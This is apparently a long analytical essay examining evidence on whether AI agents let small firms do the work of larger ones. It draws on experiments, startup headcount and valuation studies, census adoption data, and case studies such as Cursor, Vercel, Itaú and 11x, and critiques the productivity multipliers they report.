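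The Kenyan result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do for a small firm. In 2023, GPT-4 could only give advice, and the owner had to do all the work. An agent that builds the website or chases unpaid bills would help even an owner who is bad at choosing between suggestions, if those jobs are worth doing. But choosing what is worth doing is still difficult, and an agent that quickly carries out a bad idea could increase the losses.

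The two experiments had different results on who gained. Among the startups, firms that were further along at the start did not benefit noticeably more, and the rise in customers was larger among those that started with none. One possible reason is that the accelerator's workshops supplied some of the judgement that weaker Kenyan owners lacked. Another is that the startup experiment may have had few weak firms in it, because founders who get into an INSEAD programme are a much more select group than people who answer a Facebook advertisement.

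### Trials without results yet

Two registered trials should add evidence on very small businesses. A trial in Tanzania, which IPA describes in *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI*, tests spoken training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners. It runs until the end of 2026, according to its registration, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), registered by researchers in Chile and Belgium, tests a short online course on using AI for tasks such as marketing and inventory. This second trial is closer to the startup experiment because it teaches owners where AI might help.

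Only *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance* concerns agents. The trial randomly assigns founder teams to one of two conditions at a short software-building event, and judges then score their progress, originality and business plans. The event is too short for teams to sell much, so the trial will provide little evidence about revenue.

None of these experiments, finished or planned, compares a small firm using AI with a large one. The startup trial shows that some four-person teams earned more than others, but not whether any could do the work of forty people, because no firm of that size took part. Researchers can't randomly assign a company's size, but they could randomly assign projects to companies of different sizes. A group of customers might give half of their similar jobs to small teams with agents and half to established suppliers ten times their size, then compare the price,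 the delivery time and the number of faults over the following year. The large suppliers would have to be allowed to use agents too, since their customers can already buy from firms that do.

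## Workforce and revenue records of firms built around AI

Economists have used LinkedIn profiles, investors' reports of what they paid for shares, and government business registrations to study whether firms that rely on AI operate with fewer people. They generally do, but the difference is modest. In the best-known comparison, investors value a firm of 75 people built around AI about as highly as a similar firm of 100. No data so far show small firms gaining on large ones.

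### Fewer people for a similar valuation

That comparison comes from *AI-Native Firms*, by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the experiment with 515 startups. They call a firm "AI-native" if it is built around AI. The first of their two samples was 2,891 startups that went through the accelerator Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024. According to Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, 990 of these had tagged themselves as AI companies, and the other 1,901 served as the comparison group.

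The second sample was a much larger group of US startups that raised their first round of venture funding in the same years. Those companies had no tags, so Kim and Koning trained a statistical model to estimate how likely each company was to be an AI firm from its description. Given one AI firm and one non-AI firm, the model scores the AI firm higher about 81% of the time. The staff numbers for both samples came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online career profiles.

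Among the Y Combinator startups, AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than other firms of the same age and industry. In the wider sample, they had 12% fewer. Some of the difference between the two results may come from the model misclassifying firms, which would make AI-native firms and other firms look more alike.

AI-native firms in the Y Combinator sample also had a 13% larger share of engineers, and their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% smaller. But they did not employ more engineers in total. If an ordinary startup of 100 people has about 38 engineers, these figures imply that its AI-native counterpart has about 32 in a team of 75.

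If two firms are worth the same and one has 25% fewer people, each of its employees accounts for 1.33 times as much value (1/0.75). With 12% fewer people, each accounts for 1.14 times as much. If the 25% figure holds, ten people at an AI-native firm account for as much value as about 13 elsewhere.

HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the average AI startup from Y Combinator had about 13 employees, while the average for the others was 42. Most of that gap disappears when firms of the same age and industry are compared. Dividing one average by the other therefore greatly overstates the multiplier, suggesting that each person does the work of three.

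### Investors may be paying for the AI label

A startup's valuation is the price investors paid per share, multiplied by the total number of shares. It reflects expected future profits, so enthusiasm for AI can raise it even if the startup's employees produce no more than those at other firms.

Fenwick's *AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025) reports that AI startups sold shares at valuations of 20 times their revenue, compared with 8 times for other startups. At these ratios, an ordinary startup with 100 employees and $10 million in revenue would be valued at $80 million, while an AI-native firm with the same valuation would have only $4 million in revenue. If the AI-native firm had 75 employees, its revenue per employee would be about $53,000, roughly half of the ordinary startup's $100,000.

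This probably exaggerates the problem, because Fenwick attributes part of the premium to a few very large deals, and investors may be right to expect AI startups to grow faster. But a premium of only a third would cancel the whole 1.33.

The wider sample is another reason to suspect a premium. HCAMag reports that AI-native firms in it were worth 76% more per employee, and having 12% fewer employees explains less than a quarter of that difference. If both figures describe the same firms, their total valuations must have been about 55% higher (1.76 × 0.88 ≈ 1.55), which is hard to call "comparable".

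Old valuations can cause an error in the other direction. A startup keeps its last valuation until it raises money again, however badly it has done since. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* estimates that startups that have not raised money since the pandemic boom are now worth far less than their last valuation, on average as much as 68% less for one group. If ordinary startups are in this position more often than AI-native firms, the comparison understates how well AI-native firms have done.

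#### Why revenue per employee doesn't settle it

Revenue is a better measure than valuation because customers have paid it. But, as with Medvi, revenue per employee leaves out the work suppliers do, and most AI-native firms rely on suppliers. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) classified 44% of the AI-native startups they examined as highly dependent on other companies' AI models, and another 51% as making meaningful use of them.

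Suppose two firms each have $10 million in revenue. One has 100 employees and spends $1 million on outside services. The other has 75 employees and spends $3 million, mostly on AI models and computing. The second firm has 33% more revenue per employee. But after subtracting spending on outside services, the first firm has $90,000 per employee and the second has $93,000, a difference of only 4%.

Headcount comparisons also count a senior engineer and a trainee equally. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that the share of senior staff is 20% higher at AI-native firms, and that their workers are especially likely to have degrees from elite institutions. If a firm employs 25% fewer people but pays them 20% more on average, it saves only 10% on wages. These workers might also have produced more than the average employee without AI.

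### The product matters more than the tools

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could reduce the number of people a firm needs. Staff can use AI to do their own work faster, or the firm can sell a product that uses AI to do work people used to do for the customer. Buteau's example of the second is Gamma, whose customers make presentations by giving instructions to its software, whereas a traditional design agency needs more designers for every additional client.

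Claims about 10x developers and 100x salespeople concern employees using AI tools, but the smaller teams at AI-native firms seem to come from building AI into the product. Firms that did this had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. AI-native firms were also 2.6 times as likely as other firms to name tools such as Cursor or ChatGPT in their job advertisements, but firms that named them were no smaller once Kim and Koning accounted for other differences.

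Job advertisements are a crude measure of how people work, and startups that aren't hiring don't post any. By the end of the period, most software startups probably used AI tools whether or not they advertised it, so there would be little difference to detect between those that did and those that didn't. The result doesn't show that AI tools fail to save labour, but it fits the experiment with 515 startups, in which founders who used AI more didn't want to hire fewer people.

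The difference was largest among firms that deliver services, such as healthcare or tutoring, where AI-native firms had about 30% as many employees as their peers. If they served as many customers equally well, each employee would be doing the work of about 3.3 at a peer firm, but the published valuation figures are for startups in general, so there is no way to check. A tutoring company with human teachers and one that sells a tutoring app may also have very different products and prices.

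HCAMag notes that Kim and Koning call their results correlational. Founders choose whether to build an AI company, and those who want a small team may prefer a product that few people can deliver. The best engineers may also be more attracted to AI, and they would have needed fewer colleagues anyway. But the ordinary startups had access to AI too, so the 25% figure leaves out any reduction in staff that both groups made.

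### What happened to existing startups after ChatGPT

One way around the problem of choice is to study firms that already existed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their founders could not have planned for it, but some of the firms happened to employ people whose work AI could do. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, which had on average 11 employees and about $700,000 in yearly revenue.

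The researchers first calculated how exposed each startup was to AI, using the jobs its employees held just before ChatGPT's release:

exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff in the occupation × share of its tasks that AI could do)

For example, a startup might have six marketers and four warehouse workers. If AI could do half of the marketers' tasks and none of the warehouse workers', the startup's exposure would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 30%. The average in the sample was 31%. Gupta and colleagues then compared how high- and low-exposure startups in the same state and industry changed after the release.

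Most of the reported results are for a startup with an exposure of 100%, meaning that AI could do every task. Hardly any firm is like that, so the last column below gives a rough figure for an average startup by multiplying each effect by 0.31.

| Outcome | Fully exposed startup | Average startup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | −7.5% | −2% |
| Contributions to code on GitHub | +64% | +20% |
| Sales per employee | about +25% | +8% |
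| Chance of a venture funding round | +21% | +7% |
| Chance of a late-stage round | +59% | +18% |
| Total funding raised | about +50% | +16% |

For a team of 11, a 2% cut is about a quarter of one job. The paper gives a cut of 3.1% for a startup with median exposure, but it bases this on an exposure of 40.5%, while its data summary lists the median as 31%. Even a fully exposed startup has a multiplier of only about 1.25 in sales per employee, close to the figure for AI-native firms.

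Startups shrank mainly because more people left, and hiring hardly changed. The losses were among junior employees and people doing routine work. Fully exposed startups lost about 19% of their staff if the founder had a computer science degree, compared with 3–5% if the founder was non-technical. Technical founders may have been quicker to see what they could hand over to AI, although they did not gain noticeably more than others in the 515-startup experiment.

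#### Was it ChatGPT?

The main evidence that ChatGPT caused the cuts is that startups with high and low exposure followed similar trends until its release. But the drop began in the first quarter afterwards, which seems very early. The first version of ChatGPT could draft text and short code, but few firms would have reorganised their work around it within three months.

Technology companies were also cutting jobs that winter as interest rates rose. But Gupta and colleagues still found a fall in employment when they left out technology industries, technical occupations, or startups that had already raised venture money. The fall was still about 6% when they adjusted for how much of the work people could do remotely or offshore. So a general downturn in technology is unlikely to explain all of it, though something else may have affected the same jobs at the same time.

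The funding results are harder to interpret because investors wanted AI companies in 2023, so a software startup could raise money more easily by adding an AI feature. The researchers checked that the job cuts did not depend on startups with AI products, but don't report the same check for funding. The productivity results cover only the startups that the researchers could match to GitHub (20%) or to sales records (45%). GitHub contributions also have the same weakness as other counts of code.

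The method compares more exposed startups with less exposed ones, so a benefit that all startups received equally would not show up. It also measures the effect of having jobs that AI could do, whether or not a firm used AI. Exposed startups did start mentioning AI tools in more of their job advertisements, but only in about 1.4% more of them even at full exposure.

### More new firms, and smaller ones

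If AI lets a few people do work that used to take many, starting a business should become cheaper and more people should try it. Bena and colleagues tested this by comparing US industries. They measured each industry's exposure to AI using the tasks people brought to Claude in conversations from December 2024. After 2022, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in industries with above-median exposure than in the rest.

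The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. The 20% figure comes from a commercial database of businesses. The difference was 3.8% in official figures on applications to register a business, which divide the economy into only about 20 broad sectors. More than half of the detailed industries had no measurable exposure to AI, so the study largely compares office work with industries like mining and delivery. The two groups could have recovered from the pandemic at different speeds for reasons unrelated to AI.

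The additional firms were small. Technology startups in more exposed fields had almost 25% fewer employees at the end of their founding year than they would have had otherwise, down from an average of 4.6. The number of single-employee startups in these fields also rose noticeably.

Bena and colleagues also searched blogs, interviews and job advertisements for startups that demonstrably used AI in their own operations. Those founded after 2022 began with 5.4 employees on average, compared with 7.6 for those founded earlier. Startups without such evidence averaged between four and five in both periods. The AI users were still slightly larger, possibly because bigger startups write more about themselves online, which makes it easier to find out how they work.

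*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It divides the country into cells of about five square kilometres. After ChatGPT's release, cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the previous decade gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. That adds up to 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country.

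The whole increase came from firms with less than one million yuan in registered capital, while the number of larger new firms fell in the same places. The new firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and more of their founders were first-time entrepreneurs. Patents in other fields had almost no effect, which suggests that local knowledge of AI mattered more than general inventiveness. But registration records don't show whether a firm used AI, found a customer or survived its first year.

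#### The effect on jobs

The new firms are smaller, so having more of them doesn't necessarily mean more jobs overall. In the US, employment in firms less than two years old rose by 7.4% in the more exposed industries relative to the others, with no significant change in older firms. If 20% more firms had each started with 25% fewer people, employment would instead have fallen by 10% (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). But these figures come from different data, and the 25% applies only to technology startups, which are a small part of all new businesses.

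Gupta and colleagues estimated that total employment among startups fell by 0.5%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. More exposed markets had about 6% more new startups after ChatGPT's release, and the jobs these new startups created roughly replaced those that existing startups had cut. The average startup became about 4% smaller.

### Large firms use AI more

The evidence so far concerns startups, which are unusual small firms. Among all American businesses, large ones are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts figures from the Bureau's survey of businesses, conducted every two weeks, up to the release of 22 October 2026. Averaged over the latest six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% of those with 50 to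 99, and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg) puts the share among the smallest firms at about a fifth in August.

AI use rose from December 2025 to May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau was then asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" rather than in any business function.

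These percentages include any firm where at least one employee uses AI, which may make large firms look more advanced than they are. If every employee had a 1% chance of using AI at work, about 4% of firms with four employees would have at least one user, compared with 92% of firms with 250. The actual gap is far narrower, so employees of small firms may well use AI as much as employees of large ones, but this can't be checked because the survey doesn't count the users in each firm.

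Data on purchases have a similar problem. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations, with those that did not. The median buyer had 2,934 employees, and the median non-buyer 424. But a firm of ten can use ordinary ChatGPT accounts instead, and would not appear in these data.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, and that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. So the Census figures, which include every restaurant and building firm with a few employees, probably understate AI use at the startups people have in mind when they talk about small teams beating large ones.

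Nine out of ten executives in that survey said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

### Big companies with AI don't earn more per employee

If large companies get more out of AI because they can afford to connect it to their own data, the gain should appear in their accounts. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 of the largest American companies from 2016 to 2025. They had an AI model score each company's AI adoption from 1 to 5, based on its annual report. A 1 meant no sign that the company was using AI, and a 5 meant that AI was central to its strategy and operations. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored a 5.

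Companies did not have higher revenue per employee when their scores were higher. Comparing each company with itself over time, and adjusting for changes that affected all companies, the researchers found that a company had about 3% less revenue per employee when it scored 5 than when it scored 1. The 95% interval runs from about −7.5% to +1.6%. Companies in the early stages of adoption also had about 4–5% less, a statistically significant difference, but the researchers conclude that there is no meaningful link overall.

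Profit margins were about 6 percentage points higher at companies with a score of 5, but slightly lower during the early stages. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a J-curve, meaning that firms first pay to adopt AI and benefit later. Alternatively, profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI. The researchers say that none of their results show cause and effect.

The scores depend on what companies choose to write. Apple got a 1 every year, even though it sells products with AI features and employs thousands of programmers. Some companies may also write a lot about AI to impress investors, despite laws against misleading statements in annual reports.

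Revenue per employee is also slow to reflect a gain. If AI helps people work faster but the company neither sells more nor employs fewer people, the ratio doesn't change. Technology companies had considerably more employees when their scores were high than when their scores were low. They may have used AI to do more with a growing workforce, or they may have adopted it because they were growing anyway.

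### Are small firms catching up?

To answer this, researchers would need to follow the output and market share of small and large firms over several years and record how much AI each used, but none of these studies does. The Census survey counts the firms that use AI but doesn't compare their revenue. Gupta and colleagues have sales data for some startups but not for their large competitors, and Yu and colleagues have revenue data only for companies that are already very large.

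In the industries most exposed to AI, employment rose 7.4% at very young firms and did not change at older ones, so young firms' share of jobs grew slightly. This is the closest evidence to a gain in market share. But jobs are a poor measure of output if AI makes workers more productive, and many new firms close within a few years. The rise came from the number of new firms, so it doesn't suggest that any one of them was competing with a company ten times its size.

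Gupta and colleagues also compared job cuts at firms of different ages and sizes, using a larger set of 464,877 companies. With full exposure to AI, firms up to five years old lost about 12% of their staff, while firms over 25 years old with more than 1,000 employees lost about 3%. If sales stayed the same in both groups, output per employee would rise by 14% in the young firms and 3% in the old ones. The young firms would then have gained about 10% on the old ones, which would be useful for a small firm but far less than the tenfold gain ten people would need to match a hundred.

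## What companies report about themselves, and how to check it

Companies that organise their work around AI often report much larger gains than experiments or national statistics show. Their managers know the business well and can describe changes that no researcher has tested yet. But the companies choose which results to publish and what to compare them with, and many have something to sell. In the best-documented cases, an eightfold or tenfold gain is real for one team or one quantity, but not for the whole firm.

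### The best cases for the claim

The most famous small team is Anysphere, which makes Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. Admirers point out that it had only about 20 employees when it reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), or about $5 million per employee. ARR is current subscription revenue expressed as a yearly rate. Sacra's *Cursor at $100M ARR* dates the milestone to the end of 2024, roughly 12 months after ARR was $1 million. Sacra researches private companies, and the revenue figure is its own estimate.

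In sales, the most detailed account comes from Vercel, which hosts websites and makes tools for programmers. Ten sales development representatives used to sort incoming enquiries and pass the promising ones to colleagues. In 2025 an engineer spent days watching the best of the ten, noted every browser tab she opened, and turned each step into part of an agent. According to SaaStr's *Vercel Took a 10-Person SDR Team Down to 1*, she then reviewed all of the agent's output for six weeks, until she could not improve it. One person now supervises the agent in the US, and another spends about a fifth of their time on it for Europe and Asia. Running the agent costs about $5,000 a year in computing.

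In a podcast interview that Tunguz quotes, Vercel's chief operating officer, Jeanne DeWitt Grosser, said that nine of the ten moved to outbound sales, contacting people who haven't enquired. The share of enquiries that turned into sales opportunities stayed the same, so the agent was about as good as the team it replaced.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the best case in software development, a project at Itaú Unibanco, one of the largest banks in Latin America. The bank wanted a digital signature service for people without an account, and planned for four people to build it in six three-week sprints. One engineer with AI agents built it in three sprints, in August and September 2025. One agent worked out the requirements, and another turned them into detailed specifications. The engineer then wrote the business rules with GitHub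 Copilot, checking its code at each step, and left routine parts such as infrastructure to another agent, Devin.

Testers found one defect before release, and none had been found afterwards. The bank had budgeted R$492,000 for staff but spent R$60,000, plus an estimated R$5,000 to R$7,000 on AI tools. The engineer co-wrote the paper, and no independent observer followed the work, although the delivery figures come from the bank's ordinary tracking system.

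Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the saving to fewer handoffs rather than faster coding. When an agent could answer a question, people got the answer in minutes instead of waiting days for a specialist in another field. A three-person startup has few such delays, so it would probably gain less than the bank did. A large company that runs projects this way can also avoid some of the coordination work that normally puts it at a disadvantage to small firms.

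### Which quantity went up

Salesforce has published figures for nearly every stage of its own sales agent's work, and how productive the agent looks depends heavily on which figure is used. The company started using the agent in July on old enquiries that nobody had followed up. By 1 October, the agent had sent 156,000 emails, received 2,400 replies (1.5%) and booked 800 meetings, and "dozens" of deals had closed. Even if "dozens" meant 99, that would be only about one deal for every 1,600 emails.

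A multiplier makes no sense here, because Salesforce didn't have enough staff to call these people back and would have contacted almost none of them without the agent. Levie expects agents to do this kind of neglected work. Its value is the profit on the extra deals minus the cost of the agent, but Salesforce reports neither figure.

Companies also report the share of requests that AI handles. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told a conference in December 2025 that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). If every ticket took the same amount of time, the support staff could handle five times as many as before (1/0.2). But AI tends to resolve the simple ones. If the 80% used to take up only half of the staff's time, the staff could handle only twice as many. At Vercel, where the support agent handles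 93% of cases, the same calculation gives a twofold to fourteenfold gain, depending on how much staff time the remaining 7% take.

### The choice of baseline

The paper on the Itaú project has enough detail to calculate the multiplier in five ways, with results from 2 to 19. A person-sprint is one person's work for one sprint, and complexity points are the score the bank's software gives each piece of work.

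| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's plan | 24 person-sprints | 3 person-sprints | 8 |
| The team's pace on earlier projects | 16–20 person-sprints | 3 person-sprints | 5.3–6.7 |
| Hours per complexity point, as compared with earlier projects | 8.93 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| The percentage printed for that comparison | 100% | 49% (a 51% reduction) | 2.0 |
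| Hours per complexity point, from the project's records | 8.93 | 0.46 | 19 |

A fall from 8.93 hours to 2.2 is a 75% reduction, so the printed 51% must be a mistake or refer to something else. The 2.2 is suspicious too, because the engineer also completed 2.2 points per hour, according to the project's records. If someone confused points per hour with hours per point, the correct figure would be 0.46 hours and the multiplier 19.

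A multiplier of 19 is hard to believe. At 8.93 hours per point, the project's 890 points would have taken four engineers about 44 weeks, working the same hours as the lone engineer, but the bank had planned for only 18 weeks. This project may have earned more points for its effort than earlier work did, because the AI system that assigns points tends to score user interface work higher than other work that takes as much effort. The team's earlier pace is probably the best baseline, since it comes from the same people. It gives a multiplier of 5 to 7 if the new features were about as large as the old ones. That would still be remarkable for an established company with old systems.

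The fast-growing software companies that make Cursor's small team look most impressive sold their products very differently. When the security company Wiz reached $100 million in ARR, it had about 260 corporate customers paying an average of $384,000 a year. Sacra estimates that Cursor had roughly 360,000 customers, mostly individual programmers, paying an average of $276 a year. Somebody has to negotiate a $384,000 contract, but a programmer can buy a $20 monthly subscription with a credit card. A fairer baseline would be a company whose customers also signed up without help, such as Plenty of Fish, whose founder was its only employee.

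The reported size of Vercel's original team has changed in retelling. In *The shower idea that killed 18 jobs*, from the newsletter of the AI services firm Tenex, the team shrinks from twenty people to two. That is the same ratio as in Grosser's account but twice as many jobs, and in Grosser's account nobody lost a job. A SaaStr conference programme announced that Vercel had replaced 90% of the team and "saw pipeline go up", meaning that it had more potential deals in progress. The programme didn't mention that nine people had moved to outbound sales, where their job was to find more potential deals. Vercel could have expected nine extra outbound salespeople to increase the pipeline even if the agent had only kept up with the old workload.

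### People and costs outside the headcount

The agent at Vercel also takes up a fifth of an engineer's time. Adding the two supervisors' time, the equivalent of 1.4 people now do what ten used to do, so the multiplier is about 7 instead of 10. The agent freed the equivalent of 8.6 people, which is probably a small part of Vercel's workforce, since The Information reports that the company's annual recurring revenue has passed $200 million. Such an agent would transform a firm of twelve with ten people on the same task, but few firms that small receive enough enquiries to need ten people to sort them.

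An AI agent's reported running cost can leave out the pay of the people who keep it working, as it seems to for Vercel's support agent. SaaStr puts that agent's cost at about $150,000 a year "with three engineers". But the agent uses $300 of infrastructure a month and about $12,000 of AI, apparently also per month. Those two items add up to almost $150,000 a year, so the total must exclude the engineers' pay. Vercel can easily spare three engineers given its revenue, but they would be nearly a third of the staff at a ten-person company.

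The lone engineer at Itaú had help as well. An accessibility specialist approved every feature, and another person tested the service before each release. Partly because of the wait for these people, each piece of work took 15 to 20 days to finish, even as the engineer's output rose. The four-person team presumably needed the same approvals, so leaving them out does not badly distort the comparison. But the omission matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement in a new company with no such specialist on staff.

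Revenue per employee leaves out what a firm pays for AI, and for Cursor that cost is very large. Sacra reports that by April 2026 the company had only just reached a positive gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers. It was still losing money on individual subscribers, the customers who had made the small team famous. A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, 300 employees and a gross margin of 5% has $6.7 million in revenue per employee, but only about $330,000 per employee is left after direct costs to pay for salaries and offices.

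Even the number of employees can be badly wrong. Early in 2026, people online divided Cursor's reported $2 billion by about 150 employees and got $13.3 million each. But Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, had announced in November 2025 that it employed more than 250 people. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Anysphere?* lists 1,506 employees in March 2026, almost three-quarters of them in South Asia, with an average salary of $16,976. That headcount would give only $1.3 million each, but Revelio has probably included people who work for other companies.

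Kim and Koning's comparison of AI-native startups with others also relies on Revelio. A few mistakes like this matter much less in an average over thousands of firms, unless they are more common for AI firms than for the rest.

### ARR, run rate and cash

Silicon Canals points out that the $2 billion was an estimate of the company's run rate, not a year's revenue, and that it came from an unnamed person familiar with the business. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is far higher than what customers have paid over the past year. Cursor's ARR rose from about $100 million in January 2025 to $1 billion that November. If it grew by the same percentage every month, customers paid about $330 million over those ten months, a third of that $1 billion.

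A growing company can fairly report its run rate if its customers are likely to stay. 11x, which sells AI sales agents and promised that each "digital worker" would replace 11 employees, has been accused of overstating revenue from customers who could soon leave. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that 11x had signed one-year contracts that customers could cancel after three months, and had counted the full year's value as annual recurring revenue (ARR). In *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, OnlyCFO calls this the most serious accusation, because it could amount to fraud if 11x deliberately misled investors, and adds that many other companies are in a similar position.

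11x was also accused of losing 70–80% of its customers. Suppose 100 customers each sign for $50,000 a year with the option to leave after three months, and the company announces $5 million in ARR. If 75 leave at that point, having paid $12,500 each, the company receives about $2.2 million over the year and ends it with $1.25 million in ARR. 11x replied that its retention rate had risen to 79%. At that rate, $3.95 million of the $5 million would remain, so the announced figure would be only moderately too high.

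TechCrunch also found that 11x had displayed the logos of companies that were not customers on its website. These included ZoomInfo and Airtable, according to Salesmotion, which itself sells software to sales teams. 11x blamed human error for leaving the logos up. Two months later, chief technology officer Prabhav Jain replaced founder Hasan Sukkar as chief executive. In a statement quoted in Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025), Sukkar said that "different growth phases demand different leadership strengths" and did not link the change to the accusations. In October 2026, 11x was still selling an email agent and a phone agent.

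None of this shows how well the agents worked. But a buyer who leaves after three months has probably decided that the software wasn't doing the work of 11 people, since a business would be unlikely to give up that much labour to save a subscription fee. High customer losses are therefore some of the best evidence against a vendor's claimed multiplier, and one-year retention is one of the most useful numbers a buyer can ask for.

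### The firms that nobody writes about

People hear about Cursor because it succeeded, which is an example of survivorship bias. Like the winner of Altman's betting pool, it would look astonishing whether or not AI helps small teams in general. Peter Walker analyses startup data at Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups. He ends *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years* by reminding other founders that "Cursor is not the whole market".

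The number of one-person companies registered in China can be mistaken for the number that succeeded. The additional small firms that Cai and colleagues counted there had only registered, and many may never have found a customer. Chinese company law also defines a one-person company as one with a single shareholder, who may employ any number of people. A rise in these registrations would therefore not show that more people were running whole businesses alone, let alone doing the work of a larger firm.

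Even a single success shows that a result is possible, if the facts are right. Vilas Boas and colleagues write that companies used to consider one-person projects infeasible in settings like a regulated bank, and one finished project is enough to refute that view. It can't show what share of engineers would manage the same, or whether the next project would go as well.

The engineer in this case was not typical. They had more than eight years of experience, four of them at the bank, and knew enough about product design, architecture and testing to judge the agents' work in all three. Vague specifications produced unusable code whichever agent wrote it, and most of the rework came from old systems whose behaviour nobody had written down. Vilas Boas and colleagues found that people who can direct agents across so many fields are scarcer than the tools. They also worry about what happens when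 the only person who understands a project leaves. For most purposes they would prefer two engineers and a part-time product strategist, but they have not tested this.

To find out how common such results are, researchers have to choose cases before the outcomes are known. Itaú could give its next twenty suitable projects to one engineer each and publish all twenty results, including any projects that needed rescuing. The experiment with 515 startups followed every firm from the start, and about half appear to have earned nothing.

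### How long it lasted

Cursor's revenue per employee fell as the company grew, because its headcount grew faster than its revenue. The employee numbers after 2024 come from eWeek's *This Tiny AI Startup Is Quietly Disrupting Coding*, The Decoder's *Anysphere's valuation has almost tripled in the last five months*, and Cursor itself. Cursor reported over 250 employees, while The Decoder reported over 300 for the same month.

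| Date | ARR | Employees | ARR per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | $100 million | about 20 | $5 million |
| March 2025 | $200 million | about 60 | $3.3 million |
| November 2025 | over $1 billion | 250–300 | $3.3–4 million |

Revenue rose about tenfold in less than a year, while the workforce grew by a factor of at least 12. Revenue of $3.3 million per employee is still extremely high, but the figures of 20 people and $100 million describe a brief moment when the company was hiring as quickly as it could. If it already had closer to the 60 employees reported a few months later, ARR per employee would have been about $1.7 million, and the claim would be much weaker.

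The company also began hiring staff that small teams supposedly no longer need. Tabahriti's *AI coding startup Cursor, courted by SpaceX, picks London as European hub* reports that in June 2026 it announced a European headquarters in London with about 200 employees. The jobs include customer success and "go-to-market", which covers sales and marketing, according to National Technology News' *Cursor chooses London for European HQ amid EMEA expansion*. By then more than 50,000 businesses used the product, including two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and some wanted help with regulation in their own countries. Windsurf, a competitor, had already built a sales team of almost 100 to win large customers. Both companies sell agents that write software, but they apparently concluded that selling to corporations takes a lot of people.

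In August 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which by then also made AI models, completed its purchase of Cursor. Cursor (2026) cited access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips as a main benefit, because it would let the company build stronger models that cost less to run. Cursor had competed with much larger companies for several years with a small staff, but it could not supply its own computing power. This fits the earlier argument that money may be the hardest input for a small firm to replace.

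Vercel's result had lasted for several months when Grosser described it again in 2026. Grosser warned that agents can slowly stop doing their job without anyone noticing, and said somebody should spend an hour or two a day reviewing their output. If a small firm has five agents and each needs that much attention, reviewing them takes five to ten hours a day, which is a full-time job.

Some companies have gone back to hiring people for work they had given to AI. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much emphasis on cost had lowered service quality, and Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again. It kept the assistant, so the original saving could still have been real, but some of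 it came from giving customers worse service, which the figure of 700 didn't reflect. Nobody seems to know how often this happens, because companies have much more reason to publicise a saving than to announce that they have reversed one.

### A tenfold claim, worked through

Readers can apply these checks to an invented but fairly typical claim. A developer spends four hours of an eight-hour day directing agents and says the agents do that work ten times as fast as the developer could by hand. The other four hours go on meetings, planning and helping customers, which AI doesn't speed up. The four hours with agents produce what looks like 40 hours of work, and the developer claims to be ten times as productive because of AI.

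The tenfold speedup applies to tasks that fill half of the day. In those four hours the developer gets 40 hours' worth of work done, and the other four hours bring the total to 44, so the multiplier for the eight-hour day is 5.5. To convert this into value, the developer has to ask which tasks would have been worth doing without agents. Suppose half of the 40 hours is low-value extra work, such as a dashboard nobody had asked for, worth a fifth as much per hour as the rest. The agents' output is then worth 20 + 4 = 24 hours of ordinary work. Adding the other four hours gives 28, which lowers the day's multiplier to 3.5.

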